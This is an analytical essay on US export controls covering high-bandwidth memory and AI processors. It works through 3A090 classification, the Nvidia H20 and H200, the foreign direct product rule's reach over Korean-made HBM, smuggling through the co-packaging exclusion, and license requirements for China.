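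The area used for performance density includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the kind used in advanced processors. The H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. That is more than three times the limit of 4,800, so the H200 would belong in 3A090.a even if Nvidia removed all the HBM.

AMD's Fiji, a 2015 graphics processor for video games, was the first product to use HBM, as Grunewald and Akula note. Its four first-generation stacks together supply 512 GB/s. Fiji's dominant function is also processing, so 3A090.c does not cover it. It performs about 8.6 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 275, below the 1,600 at which 3A090.a and 3A090.b start. AMD would need a license to ship any one of the stacks to China by itself, but 3A090 requires no license for the four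 stacks and the processor together.

This result is harmless, and probably right, for a gaming chip from 2015. But the classification does not depend on the memory. If AMD could replace Fiji's stacks with the fastest HBM4, the chip would still have a TPP of 275 and fall outside 3A090. The exemption is wider outside the data center market, because paragraphs a and b do not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers.

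The Entity List and the restrictions on certain uses still apply to a weak processor, but they depend on the buyer's identity and intentions, which are much harder to establish than a chip's specifications.

### A processor designed around the limits

Nvidia's H20 showed that a chip outside 3A090 could matter a great deal for AI. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that by its die area of 814 mm² gives a performance density of 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it in 3A090.b.

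The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power but more memory bandwidth, 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350. That combination suits text generation. With LLaMA-3 8B, the H20 can generate at most 250 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 209 for the H100. The H100 remains far better at training and at processing long prompts.

The table compares these products using their makers' published specifications. The fourth column gives bandwidth divided by TPP, or memory bandwidth per unit of computing power.

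| Product | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Bandwidth ÷ TPP | Paragraph of 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E stack | none | 461 | n/a | c |
| AMD Fiji | 275 | 512 | 1.9 | none |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 1.7 | none |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 0.3 | a |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | 0.3 | a |

The H20 has between five and six times as much bandwidth relative to its computing power as the H200. But the ratio alone would be a poor basis for a control, because Fiji, an old gaming chip, has an even higher one. A rule meant to cover the H20 but not old gaming chips would also have to be based on total bandwidth.

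### Base dies and memory that computes

Memory and processors are becoming harder to distinguish as manufacturers add circuitry to the stack. Samsung makes the base die of its HBM4 on SF4, according to SemiAnalysis. SF4 is a 4-nanometer process that Samsung also uses for processors.

Moving the memory controller into the base die should not change the classification, because controlling the timing and location of reads and writes is still a control interface's function. A base die that also compresses data, or performs a small part of a model's calculations, is harder to classify. It does more than control the memory, but processing is not the stack's dominant function.

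The better reading is that such a stack remains in 3A090.c. The entry covers all HBM above the density limit, and the exclusion removes only packages whose main function is processing. A few helper circuits do not make processing the stack's main function. A base die could become powerful enough to make the product a processor with memory on top, but BIS set no numerical threshold for this.

The same problem is more acute for memory that computes. In 2021 Samsung presented a version of HBM2 with arithmetic units inside the DRAM dies, next to the memory cells. A stack could perform 1.2 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 19. BIS lists "in-memory processors" among the chips that 3A090.a and 3A090.b can cover. If the stack counted as one, its TPP would be less than one-eightieth of the minimum for either paragraph, and 3A090 would not require a license.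 If it counted as HBM, it would need a license because it exceeds the density limit.

Samsung's memory with built-in arithmetic units should count as HBM, because a processor uses it mainly to store data. The arithmetic units only save some data transfers between the two. The exclusion also refers to a package that combines HBM with a logic chip, while Samsung put these units on the memory dies. Still, because two words are undefined, a small amount of computing could move a stack from an entry where it needs a license to one where it is far below the limits.

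Advanced base dies could also lower a processor's calculated performance density, which BIS may not have foreseen. Older base dies did not count toward the area used in that calculation because their transistors were planar, but a base die made on SF4 has non-planar transistors. If BIS treats it as a logic die, eight HBM4 stacks would add about 1,090 mm² to a processor's area. For a processor die the size of the H100's, that would cut the calculated performance density by more than half, although the processor would be just as fast. BIS could prevent this by excluding base dies from the area.

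### How memory entered the rules for finished chips

BIS first used HBM as a warning sign. In October 2023 it told foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to treat a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a "red flag". Such a product probably needed a license, so the foundry had to ask about its use and destination. If the answers did not settle the matter, the foundry was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a license.

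By January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that its threshold of 50 billion transistors was too high. BIS wrote that chips with fewer transistors could still reach the limits in 3A090, and that a customer could order a chip just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. It required foundries and packaging companies to presume that advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise, for example by confirming that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. These rules used HBM and transistor counts as evidence of a powerful processor, and BIS still had no limit on the memory of a finished chip.

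That changed with the H20. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send the H20 to China, according to Nvidia's April 15 securities filing. The requirement also applied to any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

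The H20 requirement restricted a finished processor because of its bandwidth, whatever its computing power. But the government imposed it by notifying Nvidia, without amending 3A090. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308 the same week. BIS can issue such a notice quickly, but it binds only the company that receives it. A small chip designer that had received no notice would still find only the limits on TPP and performance density in 3A090. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that H20 licenses would be granted.

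The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a public limit on the memory bandwidth of finished chips in January 2026. Until then, BIS presumed it would deny licenses to send chips like the H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above that chip's specifications.

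Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with all its DRAM, whether or not it is in the same package, so graphics memory on the circuit board counts as well as HBM. An exporter may leave out DRAM that the chip reaches through a remote connection only if the connection's bandwidth already counts as interconnect bandwidth. A designer therefore can't get under the limit by moving memory farther from the processor.

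A measure of total bandwidth suits a finished chip better than the density formula does, because the amount of data arriving each second is what matters for a whole processor. Eighteen GDDR7 chips, which 3A090.c does not control, would add their full 2,304 GB/s to a processor's total. A processor can have five HBM3E stacks or three HBM4 stacks running at full speed and remain below 6,500 GB/s.

BIS also requires applicants to state how much DRAM is in the package. The agency therefore considers memory capacity, which the formula for bare stacks ignores, but it set no limit. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's computing power, bandwidths and memory capacity, usually by testing a sample from the batch.

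Under the remaining conditions, exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, measured in TPP, and may not delay American orders. The applicant must also describe the buyer's security and list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments from other countries.

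BIS uses the bandwidth limit to help decide how to review an application for a chip that already needs a license. A processor below the limits in 3A090.a and 3A090.b needs no application under that entry, so its exporter never has to calculate total DRAM bandwidth, and the bandwidth limit does not close the gap that Fiji illustrates.

Oddly, a Chinese company may be able to get a license for an H200 with 4,800 GB/s of HBM3E, while BIS presumes that it will refuse one for the Korean manufacturer's single, much older stack. Grunewald and Akula's rationale is that access to American chips is supposed to make Chinese companies less interested in Huawei's, while scarce memory limits how many competitive chips Huawei can make. They add that the H200 gives Chinese buyers better memory than domestic chips have, without any imports of bare stacks. Whether this approach is wise depends mostly on whether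 one worries more about the AI systems China can run now or the chips it can make later.

### The dispute over the exclusion

Smugglers have used the exclusion to move HBM to China. Grunewald and Akula reported in February 2026 that SemiAnalysis considered this smuggling contained, because the revenues of the companies involved had returned to normal. They were less confident themselves, since foreign HBM was still much better and more plentiful than China's own.

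In November 2026, The Information reported in *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* that the practice was catching on. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* says the report draws on one smuggler's account of shipping memory from Samsung and SK hynix.

The two accounts are compatible. Falling revenue at a few companies is decent evidence that those companies stopped, but others may have started. A smuggler's account is evidence that the trade exists, but little evidence of its size. Neither establishes how much HBM has reached China this way, so it would be wrong to conclude from them that the exclusion has defeated the control or that the problem is over.

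Tom's Hardware asks whether this is smuggling if it is technically legal. A low TPP does not settle that question. When BIS explained how the exclusion fits with its other rules, it cited a long-standing interpretation of the EAR on parts inside finished machines, which does not protect unusual parts built into a machine to evade a license requirement. The EAR also prohibit transactions intended to evade the regulations. A seller whose real business is supplying HBM could therefore be breaking the law even if the package is outside all three paragraphs of 3A090. But BIS would have to prove the seller's intent, probably with evidence from several countries, whereas enforcing a technical limit would require only a measurement.

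Grunewald and Akula's proposed remedies mainly concern enforcement. They want BIS to issue red-flag warnings about suspicious orders to chipmakers, packaging companies and vendors, and to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly broke the rules. They also support rewards for whistleblowers, paid from penalties, as in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. They favor raising BIS's budget by 60 percent, to $303 million.

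These measures would place relatively little burden on honest exporters. Investigations and rewards target people who have broken the law. Warnings would cause some delay, because a company that notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. But BIS could reach most of the supply by warning the three main HBM manufacturers, and relatively few weak processors use such expensive memory.

BIS could instead rewrite the technical test. Deleting the exclusion would have a limited effect, because the density formula divides bandwidth by the area of the whole package. The H200's memory would fall to the threshold of 2 GB/s per mm² in a package 49 mm square, and packages for large AI processors are often bigger than that. BIS would therefore need a separate limit on the total HBM bandwidth of a finished product.

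Choosing the limit would be difficult. A limit of 1,000 GB/s would exempt Fiji and cover the H20 and any product with one full-speed HBM3E stack, but it would not cover a product with two HBM2E stacks, which supply 922 GB/s. A limit low enough to cover a single HBM2E stack would also cover Fiji. It could also cover router chips and scientific equipment whose computing power BIS considers harmless, and their makers would then need licenses.

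The industry's complaints about the January 2025 presumption suggest the problems a badly drawn rule would cause. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly the whole US chip industry by revenue, objected that the presumption burdened prototypes made in batches of a few hundred dies. It also pointed out that a foundry may need a packaging company to vouch for a finished product before that product exists, when the company can describe only the planned design. A memory limit for finished products would cause the same problem if BIS required the HBM supplier to certify what a customer will build.

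The Semiconductor Industry Association also asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors from the presumption. If BIS was worried about small chips packaged with HBM, the association proposed limiting the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability. The same distinction might help with exports to China, where BIS could require extra checks only when a weak processor comes with HBM. That would leave most ordinary chips alone and limit the checks to products whose computing power is a poor guide to what the buyer is getting.

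## How US law reaches stacks made in Korea

The Korean manufacturer's HBM2E stack is made outside the United States and will ship directly to China. BIS can still require a license for the sale because the manufacturer used American machines to make the stack. This authority comes from the advanced computing FDP rule, § 734.9(h) of the EAR, which BIS wrote for processors in October 2022 and extended to memory in December 2024.

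Foreign direct product (FDP) rules depend on the technology, software and equipment the manufacturer used, so a product can fall under one without containing any American parts. US export law has a separate test for foreign goods with American components, based on those components' share of the product's value.

### What the rule requires

The November 2024 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* combines a test of the product with a test of its destination. In condensed form:

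subject to the EAR = listed product AND (direct product of US technology or software OR output of a US-derived plant or machine) AND covered destination or buyer

The listed products include anything "specified in ECCN 3A090", with no mention of paragraphs a or b. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore didn't need a new foreign direct product rule for high-bandwidth memory. Once BIS added the memory to 3A090 as 3A090.c, the existing rule covered it. BIS confirmed this reading when it explained the new entry. Its only change to § 734.9(h) in December was to lengthen the list of technology and software that can create the required link to the United States, from 19 control-list entries to 27.

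A product can have that connection in two ways. It can be the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR. It can also be made by a plant outside the United States, if the whole plant or a "major component" of it is a direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

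The rule covers know-how as well as hardware. If a Korean company used listed American technology to develop a process for making HBM and wanted to license that process to a Chinese company, the process could be subject to the EAR.

### American tools in a Korean memory plant

Chip designers lay out and check their circuits with software, much of it from the Californian companies Synopsys and Cadence. If a Korean manufacturer designed its stack with this software, BIS could argue that the stack is a direct product of the software. The manufacturer could answer that the software's direct product is a design file, which a factory then used to make the chip.

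The machines in the plant are enough to bring the stacks under US law, so the argument about design files hardly matters. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which are also Californian, sell equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. Samsung and SK hynix buy from all three. Lam also makes machines that etch the through-silicon vias in an HBM stack. A memory maker can't do without this kind of equipment, so one such machine meets the definition of a major component.

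The rule covers equipment "whether made in the United States or a foreign country" if it is a direct product of listed US-origin technology. A machine that Lam builds in Malaysia from its American designs therefore counts.

It also matters little where in the production process the machine is used. In a note to its equipment rules, BIS wrote that producing an integrated circuit includes making it on the wafer and then assembling, testing and packaging it. The agency said it already applies FDP rules to chips this way. A Korean company that removed every American machine from its DRAM line but still tested finished stacks on an American tester would probably remain covered.

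After assessing supply chain data, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that one can presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one qualifying US tool. BIS wrote this presumption for foreign chipmaking machines that contain chips and did not formally extend it to HBM. But the finding concerns chip factories in general, and a Korean memory plant is unlikely to be an exception. The manufacturer could try to prove that its plant is one by using its equipment records, which it knows better than BIS does.

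The Korean stack therefore passes the product test. It would pass even if American technology had contributed only a small part of its value, because § 734.9(h) sets no minimum share.

### Destination and knowledge

In the November 2024 version, the destination test covered shipments to countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS considers risky for different reasons, unless the country also belonged to one of BIS's groups of close partners. It also covered shipments anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The Korean stack meets the test on both grounds because it is going to China and the buyer is Chinese.

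The Chinese designer could not avoid the rule by having the stacks delivered to a packaging plant in Japan, because it would still be the purchaser. A note to the rule extends the test to transactions in which a company with such a headquarters is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user.

The test also covered items that would go into another product bound for a listed country, unless that product was EAR99, the category for goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list. If the Korean manufacturer sold a stack to a Taiwanese packaging company, knowing that the finished processor would go to China, the stack could be subject to the EAR on its way to Taiwan. Whether that shipment needed a license would depend on further rules about the item, destination and buyer.

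All of this depended on "knowledge", which under the EAR includes having reason to know, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by declining to ask where its memory is going. In December 2024 BIS added a red flag for orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. Its example is a distributor with no factory that orders chipmaking equipment, but it also mentions advanced computing items as a case where the seller would normally know the user. An order for HBM from a trading company with no packaging line should raise the same suspicion.

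A buyer further down the supply chain may not know how a stack was made. BIS provides a model certificate in which a supplier can state that an item would be subject to the EAR if a later sale met the destination or buyer test. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not consider it sufficient due diligence on its own.

US law already covered some sales of Korean HBM to China before December 2024 because of who the buyer was. Under a different FDP rule, a foreign-made product can be subject to the EAR if a party to the sale has a "footnote 1" designation on the Entity List, as Huawei does. This rule requires the same kind of connection to American technology but is not limited to particular products, so it could cover memory when 3A090 did not. The December change mattered most for sales to Chinese companies without this designation, like the designer in this case.

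### The new FDP rules are for chipmaking equipment

The December 2024 rule created two FDP rules, but both cover the machines that make chips, and neither brought Korean HBM under US law. One, which BIS calls the SME rule (for semiconductor manufacturing equipment), covers particularly sensitive equipment going to Macau or a D:5 country. The other covers a wider range of equipment when a company with a "footnote 5" mark on the Entity List is involved. BIS gives this mark to companies it connects with advanced chip production in China.

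| | Advanced computing rule | SME rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph of § 734.9 | (h) | (k) | (e)(3) |
| Created | October 2022 | December 2024 | December 2024 |
| Main products | Advanced processors and, since December 2024, HBM | Sensitive chipmaking equipment | Other chipmaking equipment |
| Covers a product because of a chip inside it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exempts exporters in listed countries | No | Yes | Generally yes |

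The equipment rules reach further because a machine can fall under them through a component. If a Korean company builds an etching machine entirely with its own technology but installs a control chip made in a factory that uses American tools, the chip can bring the whole machine under the EAR. BIS wanted to cover machines that Chinese companies were buying from foreign suppliers and that could not work without such chips.

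BIS included an exemption for some allies. Supplement no. 4 to part 742 of the EAR names 33 countries, most of them European, whose exporters generally don't need a US license under the equipment rules. The list includes Japan and the Netherlands, which are home to major toolmakers, but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that the listed governments belong to international export control arrangements and have the authority to control important equipment. This can't fully explain why Korea was left out, since Korea also belongs to the main arrangement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. A more likely factor is whether a country had agreed to impose its own restrictions on the equipment. BIS noted that Japan had added advanced chipmaking machines to its control list in July 2023.

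Korean toolmakers can qualify for an exemption from the SME rule. The rule requires no license for equipment sent from a country with equivalent controls, which means the country lists the same item and reviews license applications under the same policy, as long as the exporter has neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The footnote 5 rule is also milder for Korea than for most unlisted countries, because Korea is in Country Group A:5, a group of close US partners. An ordinary Korean toolmaker shipping from Korea needs a license under that rule only for equipment in ECCN 3B993, and only if Korea does not have equivalent controls on it.

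BIS wrote no exemption from the HBM license requirement for exporters in allied countries or in countries with equivalent controls. Even if Korea had been on the list, the HBM2E stack would still need a license. A Japanese company can send China an etching machine covered by the SME rule under Japanese law alone, but it would need a US license to send a stack made in Japan.

BIS did not explain the difference. Exempting Korean exporters would have defeated the control because Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's HBM. This objection is weaker against an exemption for countries with equivalent controls, which would have let Korea replace the US license with its own while keeping exporters in countries without such controls under US law. BIS offered that incentive to adopt matching controls to equipment-making countries but not to memory-making ones.

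### How Korea responded

South Korea's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy acknowledged in December 2024 that the rule might affect the country's HBM manufacturers somewhat, but expected them to limit the damage by switching to forms of export that the US rules allow. It expected little effect on Korean equipment companies because few of them made the controlled machines.

Samsung had more to lose than SK hynix. Reuters reported in August 2024, citing one unnamed source, that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. That share was probably higher than normal, because the same report described Chinese companies stockpiling memory before the expected restrictions. HBM2E matters here because Chinese demand was concentrated on that older generation, while the most advanced stacks went mainly to American processor companies.

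In January 2025 Samsung told investors that US export controls would contribute to a temporary constraint on its HBM sales in the first quarter. It also cited customers waiting for its improved HBM3E, so the fall can't be attributed to the rule alone. SK hynix was less exposed because it was Nvidia's main supplier and could sell its newest memory outside China.

Both companies had strong reasons to comply, whatever they thought of the law. They need American machines, spare parts and service for their Korean plants, and they run memory factories in China that depend on US authorization for equipment. Their cooperation is good evidence of American leverage, but it doesn't mean they or the Korean government accept the legal theory behind the rule.

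### The dispute over extraterritorial reach

China's Commerce Ministry condemned the December 2024 package as an expansion of American "long-arm jurisdiction" that interfered with trade between China and other countries. The objection has merit even for those who do not share Beijing's interests, because a Korean company is selling a Korean product to a Chinese buyer, and the Korean government can regulate the country's exports. The American connection may be a machine that the manufacturer bought years earlier to make memory for phones.

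The US defends the control's reach on the ground that foreign manufacturers use American technology. BIS wrote that its equipment rules were meant to reduce the risk of US technology contributing to advanced chip production in China. It argued that equipment restricted when it comes from the United States should also be restricted when a foreign company makes it with American technology. The same argument applies to HBM, because a foreign manufacturer that buys an American machine benefits from American research, and the US government has an interest in what the machine makes.

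A control limited to shipments from the United States would also have had little practical effect on China's supply, since most HBM comes from Korea. Samsung or SK hynix could have taken any Chinese order that a US-based supplier had to refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave foreign availability as a reason for the footnote 5 rule, and the problem is at least as serious for memory.

The practical argument is stronger than the argument that control should follow American technology. If nearly every chip factory in the world contains a qualifying tool, the tool's presence does little to distinguish products with an important American contribution from products with a trivial one. In practice, the United States uses American technology as the legal basis for claiming authority over almost all advanced chips, then applies that authority only to the products, buyers and destinations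 it selects. That may be a defensible policy.

Another objection is that foreign manufacturers will replace American tools to escape US law. BIS acknowledged in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the Export Control Reform Act requires continuous evaluation of how controls affect US technological leadership. But for HBM, § 734.9(h) gives manufacturers little reason to replace tools gradually, because a plant that removes nine of ten essential American machines is still covered by the rule. The incentive becomes strong only if a company can replace all of them, and Samsung and SK hynix are far from doing so.

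### HBM made inside China

The advanced computing rule covers plants "located outside the United States", with no exception for China. If CXMT makes a stack with an American etching machine, the stack has the same connection to US technology as one from Korea. CXMT's second-generation HBM also exceeds the density limit, so it belongs in 3A090.c.

The license requirement applies to transfers within China as well as shipments to it. Under the EAR, an in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. Read literally, the rule requires a US license when CXMT sells a stack made with US tools to a Chinese processor company.

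A company that makes its own HBM and packages it with its own processors may be an exception. Moving a stack between the company's buildings does not necessarily change the user or the intended use, so it may not count as a transfer. BIS gave a similar example for equipment, saying that moving a tool from a warehouse to the factory where the exporter always intended it to go is not an in-country transfer.

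BIS focused on imported memory in its explanation of 3A090.c and did not address Chinese-made stacks. Its closest public statement was its May 2025 guidance on Chinese AI processors. BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been developed or produced in violation of US export controls, because they were likely to depend on American design software or on equipment derived from American technology. It also warned that companies using these chips without authorization risked penalties.

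That reasoning would seem to extend to Chinese HBM, but the guidance named processors, not memory. BIS also has little chance of enforcing a license requirement on a sale between two uncooperative Chinese companies. It would have more influence over a foreign company outside China that bought, financed or serviced the memory. Restrictions on equipment are much more useful for slowing Chinese production than a license requirement for the finished stack, because they take effect before the factory can make anything.

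### The rule's worldwide scope

Six weeks after the HBM control, BIS expanded the destination scope of § 734.9(h) to all countries as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and compliance with most of its requirements was due from May 15. It would have required a license to send the most advanced AI processors to any country, with exceptions for favored destinations. It also created controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced AI models.

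A worldwide license requirement needed worldwide jurisdiction because companies outside the United States make most AI chips. Under the old destination test, a processor made in Taiwan and sold to a Polish company might not have been subject to the EAR. BIS worried about such sales because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips.

BIS left South Korea off the equipment list in December, but the AI Diffusion Rule included it among its favored destinations in January. The two lists served different purposes. The January listing made it easier for Korean companies to receive advanced processors and AI models, but it did not permit Korean memory makers to sell HBM to China.

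In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This left companies unsure which parts of the rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's worldwide scope nevertheless stayed in the regulations.

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises exporters, the new rule kept the worldwide destination scope of § 734.9(h). Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but this change does not affect the memory test.

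Keeping the scope makes sense even without a worldwide license requirement. The main new control in November covers advanced processors for data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not apply this control to a Taiwanese-made processor in a European data center unless the processor was subject to the EAR there. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the control's aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

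For HBM, a worldwide scope mainly affects sales that originally have nothing to do with China. Suppose a Korean manufacturer sells a stack to a Taiwanese packaging company for an American customer that will use the finished processor in the United States. The stack would not have been subject to the EAR under the 2024 destination test, but it is under a worldwide scope because every destination counts. The sale to Taiwan still does not need a license under the HBM control.

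If a trader in Taiwan diverts a stack by reselling it to a buyer in China, the stack is already subject to US law, and BIS doesn't have to prove that the trader knew its destination to establish jurisdiction. This should make it somewhat easier to pursue intermediaries, though BIS still has to find the shipment. Knowledge still matters elsewhere, including in the separate license requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China.

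The new scope does not change how the rule treats the Korean stack offered directly to the Chinese designer, which has met the destination test since December 2024. It also leaves the density limit and the exclusion for co-packaged processors unchanged.

The data center control leaves out 3A090.c. It applies when a data center, or a linked group of them, provides the covered companies with a TPP of more than 12 million, equal to about 760 Nvidia H200s. A bare HBM stack has no TPP and can't serve a remote customer until someone joins it to a processor, so including HBM would have made little sense.

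BIS also began to require licenses for advanced processors sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considered the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. The new license requirement probably does not cover bare HBM, because BIS put it in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii), a paragraph from which it had expressly excluded 3A090.c in December 2024. A Korean manufacturer can therefore probably still send stacks without a license to a Malaysian packaging plant for a customer with no Chinese parent, although the stacks are now subject to the EAR when they arrive.

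## Who needs a license and how applications are decided

The Korean manufacturer's HBM2E stack is subject to US law, but so are many goods that need no license. High-bandwidth memory needs a license if it is going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, whoever the buyer is. Memory going anywhere else needs one if it is for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places.

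The location of a company's headquarters also affects how BIS decides the application. BIS is likely to grant a license for an American or Korean company with a plant in China and to refuse one for a Chinese company.

### Shipments to China, Macau and other embargoed countries

The first requirement, in § 742.6(a)(6)(i)(B) of the EAR, applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers HBM "to or within" Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For US export controls, China includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster points out, so a Chinese buyer can't avoid the requirement by taking delivery there. BIS named Macau separately because it is not in D:5.

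This requirement applies regardless of what the seller knows about the buyer. BIS exempts low-value shipments of some controlled goods, but not of anything in 3A090, so even one sample stack for a laboratory in Shanghai needs a license.

### Chinese-owned buyers in other countries

A destination requirement alone would be easy to avoid, because a Chinese chip designer could have its Singapore subsidiary buy the memory. BIS therefore added a second requirement, in § 744.23(a)(3)(i)(B), for HBM going to any country outside Macau and D:5 "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS had applied the same idea to processors since November 2023.

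The word "for" matters if the Chinese designer hires a Taiwanese company to do the packaging. The Korean manufacturer would then ship the stack to Taiwan, and the Taiwanese company might pay for it. But the stack would still be for the Chinese designer, so on the most natural reading the shipment needs a license.

Unlike the destination requirement, the ownership requirement applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the ownership, which helps a seller who made proper checks but was deceived about a customer's Chinese parent company. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) advises exporters of processors to trace each customer's ultimate owners, wherever the customer operates, and the same advice makes sense for HBM.

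Some ownership structures are hard to classify. The paragraph sets no percentage of shares at which a shareholder becomes a parent, so a Singapore joint venture split evenly between a Chinese and a Korean company could be classified either way. A Chinese startup could also make a Singapore company its ultimate parent and move its head office there. BIS might argue that the real headquarters was still in Beijing, but it would need evidence about how the company is run. An exporter unsure of a customer's status can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

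### Why HBM needs a license for fewer countries than processors

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the HBM rule, advanced processors needed a license for most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Vietnam and much of the Middle East. BIS expressly left HBM (3A090.c) out of that broader requirement, so an unrelated company in Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates could buy it without a license. Exporters label such shipments "NLR", for "no license required". The Entity List and the restrictions on certain uses still apply to them.

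BIS did not separately explain the narrower requirement, but the control's purpose implies a reason. The control was meant to slow China's production of AI chips, and almost no one in the additional countries was designing chips that would compete with Huawei's. A bare memory stack is useful only to a company that can package it with a processor. A finished processor, by contrast, can be used by anyone with a data center, and a data center in Dubai could train models for a Chinese customer.

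A broader requirement would also have disrupted packaging, because memory often crosses several borders before it reaches a customer and many packaging and testing plants are in Southeast Asia. BIS wrote that since 2022 it had calibrated its chip controls to affect advanced production in China without significantly affecting global commercial supply chains.

The narrower requirement makes diversion harder to notice. If a trader in Vietnam buys HBM and later resells it to a Chinese company, the trader needs a license for the resale. But the original seller did not have to apply for one, so BIS may not know about the first sale. It has to rely on the seller becoming suspicious of an unusual order, or on an investigation after the resale.

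A company exporting HBM from the United States must write "3A090.c" on the commercial invoice, even when it doesn't need a license. This helps later buyers a little, and a trader who receives the invoice would have trouble claiming not to know that the memory was on the control list.

### Software, technology and foreign employees

The destination requirement also covers software (3D001) and technology (3E001) for developing or producing 3A090.c memory. For example, a US company needs a license to email its instructions for stacking and connecting DRAM dies to a plant in China, even if it ships no memory.

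The ownership requirement is narrower. The text of § 744.23(a)(3)(i)(B) lists only items in 3A090.c, although ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* describes the requirement as covering software and technology as well as memory. BIS's explanation of the rule could give the same impression, because it describes how the agency would review applications for "related" technology and software going to Chinese-headquartered companies, as if those shipments always needed a license. The regulation's text should prevail over the explanation.

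On that reading, a US company could send HBM production technology to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore without a license under either HBM requirement, but the subsidiary would need a license to forward it to China. This is a weak point because a file is much easier to forward unnoticed than a shipment of chips.

BIS deliberately excluded HBM technology from a neighboring provision on Chinese companies that send processor designs to foundries in other countries, explaining that the provision was aimed at logic chips. However, a similar provision in § 742.6(a)(6)(ii) covers technology for "3A090" with no exception for paragraph c, apparently because of an oversight. Read literally, it could require a US license when a Chinese company designs an HBM stack with American software and sends the design to a plant in Malaysia.

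Neither HBM requirement restricts what companies share with their foreign employees. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A "deemed reexport" is the equivalent in a third country, for example when a Korean company shows American technology to a Chinese engineer in Korea. BIS exempted both, so Micron doesn't need a license under the HBM rule to let a Chinese engineer in Idaho work on its newest stacks.

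Without the exemption, memory companies would have had to apply for licenses for some of their own engineers or move them to other work. The risk is that an engineer learns the process and then joins CXMT. The exemption does not allow the engineer to send the company's files to China, which would be an ordinary export, but it can do little to stop the engineer from using what they remember.

### The review policy

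A foreign company can apply to BIS directly or through an agent in the United States. The application identifies the goods, the quantity, the parties and the intended use. BIS normally shares it with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under the regulations, the government has 90 days, not counting certain delays, to decide or to refer a disagreement to the president. If BIS intends to refuse, it must give its reasons, and the applicant has 20 days to respond.

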